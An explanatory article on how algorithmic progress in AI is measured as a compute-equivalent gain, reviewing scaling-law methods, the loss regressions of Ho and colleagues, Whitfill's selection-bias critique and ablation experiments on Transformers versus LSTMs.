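# How reliable are compute-equivalent estimates of algorithmic progress in AI?

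## How better algorithms are expressed as a saving in compute

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation developers need to train a model to a given level of performance. Most published estimates for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, put it at several-fold a year, so that reaching the same result takes perhaps a third or a tenth as much computation as it did the year before. The research group Epoch AI collected these estimates and found that their error bars together run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The name is also a little misleading, because most estimates include savings from better training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the total.

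Researchers usually state the saving as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which an older method's compute would have to grow to match a newer method's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) popularised the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason in steps. The techniques' inventors had tested them on different tasks, and a gain of five percentage points on one test may be a bigger improvement than the same gain on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique.

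### Compute, loss, benchmarks and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, a language model's training compute is six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. A model with 13 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^23, and outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are near 2 × 10^25.

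Performance is harder to pin down, and researchers measure it in two different ways. The older measure is *loss*, also called log-perplexity. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, giving a probability to every possible continuation. Its loss is the average, over a text it has not seen, of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a loss of zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's internal code. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%. Both models could hold a fluent conversation, but despite this small difference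 in loss, GPT-4 could also work usefully through a problem in written steps.

The other yardstick is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. A typical example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 whose history the newsletter Understanding AI has traced. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and when every new model scores about 90%, the test does little to distinguish them.

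A *scaling law* ties either kind of measurement to compute. Researchers train or collect models of different sizes, plot performance against compute, and fit a curve through the points. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, though each further improvement costs more than the last, which is why these plots nearly always have compute on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. A single benchmark behaves less conveniently. Its scores sit near the bottom while the questions are too hard, climb, and flatten out near the top. To get round this, some researchers combine many benchmarks into one *capability score*, a single number for a model's ability, and assume that it rises in a straight line:

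score = *a* + *k* × log10(compute)

The slope *k* is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI considers the straight line a reasonable approximation for this kind of index but a poor one for raw benchmark scores.

### Shifting the curve sideways

Suppose a laboratory plots capability against training compute for its current method, using a logarithmic scale for compute, and gets a line. It then finds a better way to filter its training data. Models trained with the filter need less compute to reach a given capability, so their line lies to the left of the old one. Because the compute scale is logarithmic, shifting the line left by a fixed distance means dividing the compute needed by a fixed factor, called the compute-equivalent gain.

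Davidson and colleagues set out the calculation in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* by the old method, using the best balance of model size and data for that budget, and record its performance *p*.
2. Train a model with the same compute *C* by the new method, and record its performance *p*\*.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ at which the old method would also have reached *p*\*.
4. Divide: the gain is *C*′/*C*.

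Researchers can measure *p* and *p*\*, but they mostly have to infer *C*′ from a scaling law, because hardly anyone will pay for an enormous training run with an outdated method.

Sometimes researchers can estimate the saving by comparing existing models, without fitting a curve. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20×. The weakness of this method is that the two models also differed in other ways, including their training data. The gain also held only for some tasks. The tools, which included a translator, did not significantly improve translation.

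A model's *effective compute* is its training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of its training method. If a method has a gain of 10× over a reference method, a 10^25 FLOP training run with it counts as 10^26 FLOP, because the reference method would have needed that much compute to produce an equally capable model. Effective compute is meaningful only relative to the reference method, and estimates that use references from different years or with different architectures will give different values for the same model.

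Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits this scheme badly. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took only 3% as much compute to train, an apparent saving of more than thirtyfold. But the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI also points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but doesn't let the developer of the best model reach a higher level with the same compute.

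### What ten points are worth

Take a new method that scores 10 points higher than the old one at equal compute. How large is the compute-equivalent gain? Nobody can tell from the 10 points alone. If tenfold compute buys 10 points with the old method, the old method needs ten times the compute to catch up, and the gain is 10×. If tenfold compute buys only 5 points, catching up takes two tenfold increases, and the same experimental result now counts as 100×. With a slope of 20 points it would be about 3×. In general,

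gain = 10^(points gained / *k*)

The slope is in the exponent, so a modest error in it produces a large error in the estimated gain. The less the old method benefits from extra compute, the larger the new method's estimated gain.

Davidson and colleagues made several estimates of this kind. One was for LATS, an elaborate program that lets a model search through many possible courses of action. It scored 71 on a question-answering test, against 32 for a simpler program called ReAct. To convert this 39-point gain into compute, they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which scored 15 points lower with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gain was therefore worth 10^(39/15), or about 400×. They called the figure very uncertain because only two models set the slope. If the gap between the models had been 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90×, and at 10 points it would have been nearly 8,000×.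 Their estimate for a better way of training a checker for mathematical solutions was much smaller. The method added 8 points on a test where 200 times the compute had added 20, which gives 200^(8/20), or about 8×.

Their largest estimates come from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model with extra training on carefully cleaned scientific text. A straight-line fit put the gain from that extra training at 5× on GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, and at 1,700× on MATH, a harder set. When Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the MATH figure rose to 1,200,000×. They found some of these numbers implausibly high and attributed them to the straight-line fit. In a direct comparison on MATH, the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model with 67 times its training compute, so the gain from the extra training was more than 67×, but any higher figure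 depends on the fitted line.

The choice of older models matters as much as the choice of curve. Davidson and colleagues first used PaLM models to estimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and found gains of about 9× or more on several tests. The largest PaLM had been trained on too little text for its size, so it performed worse than it should have for its compute, which flattened the baseline and inflated the gain. When they repeated the estimate with Anthropic models, whose size and training data were probably better balanced, the gains on seven tests were between 1.2× and 2×. Some of the drop occurred because the second set of tests had less mathematics in it. On an eighth test, the larger Anthropic model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05×.

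### Two directions of measurement

The saving in compute can be measured in two ways, which people often confuse. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, distinguishes them in the note *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). One is how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match the performance of 2024's. The other is how much less compute the algorithms of 2024 would need to match the performance of 2020's.

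If the two lines are parallel, the answers agree. Suppose the old method scores 40 with 10^24 FLOP and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while the new method scores 50 with 10^24 FLOP and has the same slope. The old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach 50, ten times what the new method used, and the new method needs 10^23 FLOP to reach 40, a tenth of what the old method used.

Suppose instead that the new method has a steeper line, gaining 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, and nothing else changes. The old method still needs ten times more compute to reach 50. But the new method drops from 50 to 40 over half a tenfold step, so it needs about 3 times less compute to match the old method's score of 40. Both 10× and 3× correctly describe the same improvement. The gain is now also *scale-dependent*, meaning that it changes with the amount of compute. At 10^25 FLOP the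 new method scores 70 and the old one 50, and the old method would need a hundred times the compute to reach 70.

Davidson and colleagues regard the two definitions as equally valid but warn against comparing figures across them. The choice of definition matters little when the curves are nearly parallel, but training experiments have shown that real curves are not always parallel. The two figures also differ more when the methods being compared are further apart. They may be almost the same for neighbouring versions of an architecture, but may not be for methods from 2014 and 2024.

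### Loss or test scores

For a long time, the obvious way to measure progress was to fix one level of performance and track how much less compute was needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, measuring how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. The result can depend heavily on the level chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites later work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which the time it took for the required compute to halve differed by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy they picked. Erdil and Besiroglu then fitted a scaling law to all the data at once, which in effect averages over the levels. This removes the arbitrary choice, but it requires a lot of good data and assumes a curve that, as Ho acknowledges, is unlikely to be exactly right.

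The choice between loss and benchmark scores raises the same problem. OpenAI's Pachocki argues for loss because it has stayed in use from one generation of models to the next, while the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely exhausted by the time of GPT-4. He also lists its weaknesses. Text has some unpredictability that no model can remove. Nobody knows how much, and as models approach that limit, a small fall in loss may reflect a large gain in ability. Laboratories also test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even for equally good models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on Pachocki's post, quotes Microsoft reporting 0.819 for its own model, a figure comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same tokens and OpenAI lent it the test data.

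The biggest gap in loss as a yardstick is that it describes pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a great deal afterwards, above all through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, set loss against a capability score that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

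| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss shows almost no improvement between GPT-4o and o3, while the capability score rises by 22 points. The two measures also rank o3 and GPT-4.5 in opposite orders. Part of the difference comes from extra compute in the later phase of training, so those 22 points are not all algorithmic progress. Still, a yearly gain calculated from loss and one calculated from benchmark scores are estimates of different things.

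Both kinds of estimate depend on two assumptions. The first is that researchers know how the older method's performance would have risen with more compute, often at scales far beyond any model that anyone trained. The second is that scores are comparable, so that equal scores mean equal ability even when they come from different tests, years or companies. Most of the remaining evidence in this field concerns how well these assumptions hold.

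### What forecasters do with the figures

Forecasters want effective compute because it puts hardware and algorithms on one scale. If a laboratory's training compute grows fivefold in a year and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute grows fifteenfold, and a forecaster can extrapolate that growth to the level they think some future ability requires. Errors in the yearly rate compound quickly. Over five years, a gain of 3× a year multiplies to about 240×, and a gain of 10× a year to 100,000×. A well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra originally put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Epoch AI reports one critic's estimate that this was more than a decade too late because Cotra had assumed too little algorithmic progress.

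The figures matter even more in the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could cause runaway acceleration. The usual model centers on a parameter *r*, defined so that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2^*r*. Progress speeds up even with a fixed stock of hardware if *r* is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and many of them assume that algorithms have historically improved by 3× a year. Since *r* is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, assuming 10× instead would roughly double those estimates, enough to move many of them from below 1 to above it.

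Some forecasters also estimate how large such an acceleration would be. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a median guess of a millionfold increase in effective compute in the first year after AI takes over AI research entirely. At the recent pace, which the author puts at about fifteenfold a year, that increase would take some five years. To gauge what it would mean in practice, the author looked at exams with a known spread of human scores and found that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The author calls the whole exercise speculative.

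Others look for signs that the acceleration has already begun. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes an investigation of Anthropic that METR, an independent research organisation, published in November 2026. METR estimated that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. The 1.9 means that the pace of real improvement roughly doubled only if a one-point rise in score reflected about as much added ability in 2026 as it had a year or two earlier.

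## Regressions on language-model loss from 2012 to 2023

The figure of 3× a year that many forecasters assume comes from a statistical study of published language models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered losses that researchers had reported since 2012 and fitted a single curve to them, with model size, amount of training text and date as the inputs. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. The study covers only pretraining and is observational. Ho and colleagues did not choose which models other people trained or how large those models were, so they had to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute afterwards.

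### The models and the curve

The losses come from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older corpus. Researchers have tested language models on these datasets for many years, which makes it possible to compare old and new models on the same text.

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models, most of them from about 200 papers, and tested 25 themselves. They could use only the 231 models whose loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text they knew. They then kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more. They also left out distilled models and a few other kinds that they expected to scale differently. Of the usable models, 103 were transformers, the architecture from 2017 that underlies today's chatbots. Most of the others were recurrent networks, an older design that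 reads text one token at a time.

For the curve they started from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, which researchers call the Chinchilla law:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The second term is the error that remains because the model is finite, and the third is the error that remains because its training text is finite. Ho and colleagues let both errors shrink as the years pass, even when *N* and *D* stay the same:

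*L* = *E* + (*A* / *N*^α) × e^(−*gt*) + (*B* / *D*^β) × e^(−*ht*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first version of the study |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | Years since a reference date | Known for each model |
| *E* | Loss that no model can remove | Set to zero |
| *A*, *B* | Starting size of the two errors | A separate pair for each text collection |
| α | How quickly the first error falls as models grow | 0.068 |
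| β | How quickly the second error falls as training text grows | 0.040 |
| *g* | Yearly fall in the first error at a fixed model size | 0.004 |
| *h* | Yearly fall in the second error at a fixed amount of text | 0.036 |

The rates *g* and *h* represent algorithmic progress. If *h* is above zero, a model from 2020 has a smaller error than a model from 2015 that learned from the same amount of text. The later model's *effective data* is the amount of text the earlier model would have needed to match that smaller error. Its *effective size* is defined in the same way, with model size in place of text.

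### From the curve to 22,000×

With the values in the table, a year of progress reduces the second error as much as multiplying the training text by e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5. For model size, the factor is e^(0.004/0.068), or about 1.06. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the two factors multiply to about 2.6× a year, and the compute needed halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a slightly different figure, 8.4 months, because they repeated the fit on many randomly resampled versions of the dataset and took the median. 95% of their results fell between 4.5 and 14.3 months. Rounding these figures to 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14, gives a gain of about 2.8× a year (range 1.8× to 5.3×).

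Nearly all of that gain is on the data side, but the study can't establish that researchers mostly learned to use text better. Neither *g* nor *h* is significantly different from zero on its own, and in the resampled fits one tends to be high when the other is low. Only their combined effect is fairly stable. Anson Ho added in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to the model-size side. The method also can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of using the same text better.

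Ho and colleagues extended the yearly rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000×, which corresponds to a halving every 7.5 months. The total is very sensitive to the rate. A halving every 8 months gives about 12,000×, and the ends of the 5-to-14-month range give roughly 3 million× and 210×, respectively.

No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because observing such a gain would require an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute, and early researchers are unlikely to have built one. They also caution that some innovations may stop helping as models grow and others may do little for small models, so one cannot conclude that modern methods could reproduce any large old model with 22,000 times less compute. Later experiments, covered in the next section,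 tried to identify which innovations could account for a gain that large.

Even 22,000× is smaller than the growth in actual compute over the same period, which Ho and colleagues estimated at around a millionfold. Averaging over the possible ways to divide the credit, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to algorithms. They also estimated the transformer's contribution, using a model in which it lowers the loss by a constant proportion. Its estimated compute-equivalent gain over the other architectures was 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. A gain of 7.2× equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

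### How far the answer moves

Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of the formula, including the one above, each with six settings of a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, for a total of 90 candidates. Some versions allowed progress only in the use of data, or only in the use of parameters. Others gave each text collection its own rate of progress, gave transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents α and β change over time. To compare the candidates, the team removed one model from the dataset, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

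Most of the candidates scored about the same on the test. The best had an average squared error of 0.0485, but the team chose one with an error of 0.0486 because it had two fewer parameters. All but one of the 15 candidates had errors below 0.054 at their best setting. A curve with no algorithmic progress had an error of about 0.063, so including the date clearly improves the predictions. However, many different accounts of how progress works predict almost equally well.

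The team also varied other choices one at a time. The first version of the study gives these results, with the yearly gains calculated from the medians:

| Analysis | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 2.7× |
| Ten best-predicting candidates together | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 2.9× |
| *E* estimated instead of set to zero | 8.8 (4.2–18.7) | 2.6× |
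| Allowance for similar models from the same paper | 8.1 (2.9–13.8) | 2.8× |
| Allowance for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0–17.1) | 2.8× |
| Repeated passes over the text count as more data; one pass assumed where the number is unknown | 9.1 (4.8–16.9) | 2.5× |
| The same, without the models whose number of passes is unknown | 3.5 (1.4–20.9) | 11× |

Most of these changes hardly move the median, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on those choices. The estimate is more sensitive to the treatment of around 90 models for which nobody reported how many times the training text was used. The last two rows differ only in whether they include those models, and leaving them out raises the yearly gain from 2.5× to 11×. When the team fitted the preferred curve to the non-transformers alone, the median was 8.8 months, but the interval was so wide that it included negative values, which would mean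 that algorithms had become worse.

A simpler curve that used only total compute, without distinguishing parameters from text, gave very different results, with halving times of one to five months, or between 5× and 4,000× a year. Ho and colleagues rejected it because it predicted losses very badly, with a squared error of 0.72, and because it ignored the balance between model size and training text, which varied by more than five orders of magnitude among their models. The fitted exponent on compute was only 0.004, which would mean that extra compute barely helps, and a slope that flat inflates the estimated algorithmic gain.

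The estimates changed again in the version published at the NeurIPS conference in late 2024. There, Ho and colleagues report a halving time of 6.1 months for the preferred curve, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the candidate curves gives 7.5 months. The headline estimate is still a halving "approximately every 8 months", but the abstract now gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months instead of 5 to 14. That interval corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.5× to 64×. A gain of 64× a year, sustained for nine years, would come to more than 10^16, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. They also lowered their estimate of the gain from the better balance of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, from 4× to 1.6× for a model as large as PaLM.

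None of these intervals fully accounts for problems with the losses themselves. Ho and colleagues often could not check exactly how the original researchers had measured them. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, by about 10%. In one experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training mix, without increasing the total amount of text, lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to three to four years of progress at that rate. The study counts better data as algorithmic progress, but some of this improvement presumably came from training on text that resembled the test. Ho and colleagues expected such effects to add noise or appear as one-off jumps, and doubted that changes in testing could explain a fall of 10% every year.

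### Compute and date rise together

Even with perfect measurements, it would be hard to tell whether more compute or better algorithms lowered the loss, because developers have used more compute nearly every year and their algorithms have improved over the same period.

Suppose developers use four times as much compute each year and loss falls by 6% a year. If doubling compute lowers loss by 2% when algorithms stay the same, the two doublings account for 4 of the 6 percentage points. The other 2 points come from algorithms and are equivalent to one more doubling of compute, a gain of 2× a year. If doubling compute lowers loss by only 1%, the extra compute accounts for 2 points and algorithms for the other 4, which are equivalent to four doublings, a gain of 16× a year. Halving the assumed effect of compute raises the estimate from 2× to 16× because more of the fall in loss is attributed to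 algorithms and each point is equivalent to more compute.

If the data had only one model from each year, more compute and better algorithms would each explain the fall in loss perfectly. Researchers can separate the two only because models published at about the same time differ in size. If the larger ones have much lower losses, compute matters more and algorithms account for less of the improvement over the years. Ho and colleagues list the simultaneous growth of scale and algorithmic quality among their study's limitations, and Epoch AI's summary for general readers, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, repeats the warning.

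The same difficulty affected the image-recognition study that introduced this method. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used results from more than a hundred models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They treated a model's accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with compute and date and the other with the number of training images and date. They found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.4× to 8×.

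The interval is wide partly because the data do not determine precisely how much compute helps. The estimate depends on the ratio of the date coefficient to the compute coefficient, and the interval for the compute coefficient alone runs from 0.075 to 0.229. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that very different combinations of parameters could fit the data about equally well. When they refitted the curve to resampled data, a very different combination fit best 2–5% of the time, depending on the version of the formula. The effect of extra training images was so poorly determined that they had to build in an assumption that all the coefficients were small. Without it, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values.

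The language study found that nearly all of its gain came from more efficient use of data, while the image study found that most of its gain came from more efficient use of compute. The two fields may have differed, but this contrast is weak evidence of that because the split between data and compute in the language study was so unstable.

Both studies also assume a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu say they did so because their data were too sparse to estimate each year separately, and that the constant rate should not be read as a finding. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by allowing different rates before and after a chosen year. With the cutoff at the start of 2017, they estimated much faster progress afterward, but with the other cutoffs between 2016 and 2020 the difference was usually slight. They found no strong evidence of a sharp acceleration and noted that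 they could easily have missed a smaller one with their data.

### Hidden differences between laboratories

Comparing models from the same year solves the problem only if algorithm quality was unrelated to model size. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the two were probably related.

His starting point is that *g* and *h* depend on nothing but the date. Taken literally, this means that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. In 2025, Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than its rival xAI, and neither could have been ahead of a university group. Whitfill therefore adds a hidden quantity, ε, for how far a laboratory's algorithms are above or below the trend for that year. To simplify the algebra, he considers very large models, for which the model-size error disappears, and sets *E* to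 zero. Taking logarithms then gives

ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − *ht* − βε

Researchers know the loss, the amount of text and the date, but not ε, so they leave it out of the regression. Omitting ε doesn't bias the estimates if it is unrelated to the amount of text. But a laboratory can judge its algorithms from small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for, and the results may well affect that decision.

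If laboratories with better algorithms also train on more text, their losses are low for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole difference to the text and overestimates β. Growing datasets then seem to explain most of the improvement over the years, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low.

Suppose that laboratories with worse algorithms train on more text to compensate. Their large training runs end up only slightly better than their rivals' smaller runs, so extra text appears to help very little and the estimate of β is too low. The regression then attributes to the date some of the fall in loss that larger datasets caused, so it overestimates algorithmic progress.

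The rate of progress is *h*/β, and an error that lowers β also raises *h*, or the reverse, so both errors push the rate in the same direction. Whitfill proves that the bias in the rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and the amount of text. The proof assumes that datasets grew over time, that more text helps, that algorithms improved, and that the correlation is not too strongly negative.

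He is unsure which case is closer to the truth. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the published rate too low. But a company that only wants the best model on the market has less reason to pay for a huge training run if better algorithms have already put it ahead.

Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the bias could be. He kept the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data but generated artificial losses, with β set to 0.37 and a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year, about half of what they had found. He drew ε at random, with a standard deviation equal to half the average progress since the reference date. He then varied the correlation between ε and dataset size from −1 to 1, keeping ε unrelated to the date, and ran 1,000 simulations at each value. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the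 correlation was 0.5 and 93% a year when it was −0.5.

These percentages are continuous growth rates, so a true gain of about 1.6× a year appeared as 1.2× in one case and 2.5× in the other. The higher figure is almost exactly what the data term in Ho and colleagues' first version implies. A moderate negative correlation could therefore produce their estimate even if the true rate were half as fast. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

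He also gives a tentative reason to think the published rate is too high. Hoffmann and colleagues, and a later team that reanalysed their results, estimated β from experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, so hidden differences in quality could not distort it. They got about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and *h* stays the same, the published rate is about nine times the true one.

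That factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not the yearly gain of 2.8×. Growth nine times slower would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the yearly gain to about 1.12×. The total gain from 2014 to 2023 would fall from 22,000× to about 3×.

But 1.12× is too tentative to use as the corrected figure. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and suggested it came from the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where the Chinchilla law is hard to distinguish from an older, flatter scaling law. The formulas also differ. Hoffmann and colleagues subtract the irreducible loss before measuring how quickly the rest falls, while Ho and colleagues set it to zero, which by itself makes a curve look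 flatter. When Ho and colleagues did estimate it, their exponents hardly changed, but they reported trouble getting plausible values for it.

In his 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He accepted that laboratories clearly differ in their algorithms and data, and that growth could be as much as nine times slower than his study had estimated. He also noted that Whitfill had found a bug in the study's code, though fixing it changed the numbers little. Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, partly because other methods, including estimates from benchmark scores, also give high rates. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate from models whose developers chose their own compute. Ho suggests looking for something that changed how much compute laboratories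 used without changing their algorithms, or running experiments in which researchers set both.

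## Training experiments and gains that grow with scale

Researchers who train the models themselves decide how much compute each method gets, so they can avoid the bias that Whitfill described. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find out which inventions could account for the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. At small scale, the inventions they tested fell far short of it. The team concluded that most of the gain appears only in large models and comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text.

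The first version of the study, from November 2025, put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930×. The revised version of November 2026 puts it at 3,360×, although the abstract Gundlach and colleagues published with the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference still has the older figure. The revision hardly changes the average yearly gain over the eleven years, which falls from 2.23× to about 2.1×.

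### Removing one component at a time

The reference method is the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading recurrent network before 2017. The newer method is a Transformer with refinements that developers have adopted since. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on C4, a collection of web text. Their Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and their LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

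One set of experiments replaced individual components of the modern Transformer with their predecessors, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The experiments covered the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), the way the model encodes word order, normalization (the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range), and several other components. No single replacement increased the compute needed by as much as 4×. Replacing either the Adam optimizer or the newer form of normalization roughly doubled it, and most of the other replacements increased it very little.

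Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the combined gain was only 7.9×. A likely reason is that the components overlap. If two components each make training more stable, the second helps less once the first is in place. Multiplying the gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate total progress.

For the changes it did not test, the team used estimates from other papers: about 2× for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. In the first version, these brought the small-scale total to about 60×. That total is probably generous because it multiplies gains that may overlap, yet 22,000× is still more than 350 times as large.

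In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested some similar components in small copies of GPT-2. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and divided the number of steps the unmodified model took by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
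| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same calculation) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Here the gains nearly multiply. The product of the first three is 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one, only slightly above the combined results. So how much the gains overlap depends on which components one combines.

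But the combined gain also fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues classify these three changes as independent of compute, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The test also ran for only 50,000 steps, while full training takes roughly 600,000, so it may favor changes that mainly speed up early learning.

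The last two rows are supposed to show the opposite pattern, with changes that hurt small models but help larger ones. They are weak evidence for it because the published table is inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the unmodified model's 3.542. Sparse attention must therefore have matched the unmodified model before the end of training, which by the study's definition is a gain above 1×, not the table's 0.96×. Multi-query attention has the same problem.

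### Two lines with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove. The fits for the remaining *reducible loss* are:

Transformer: 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

A plot of reducible loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, shows a straight line for each architecture, and the Transformer's is steeper. Ten times more compute lowers the Transformer's reducible loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%.

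An LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP has a reducible loss of 39.7 × 10^−1.072, or about 3.36. The Transformer's line reaches the same loss at about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so it needs 7 times less compute. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget the study uses for a frontier model in 2023, would have a reducible loss of about 1.31. The Transformer would reach that loss with 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 365 times less compute.

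If we start from the Transformer instead, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would give it a reducible loss of about 0.76, and an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match that. The gain is then about 3,600×, ten times larger than when we start from the LSTM, even though the two lines and the starting compute are the same. This larger figure is what "compute-equivalent gain" usually means.

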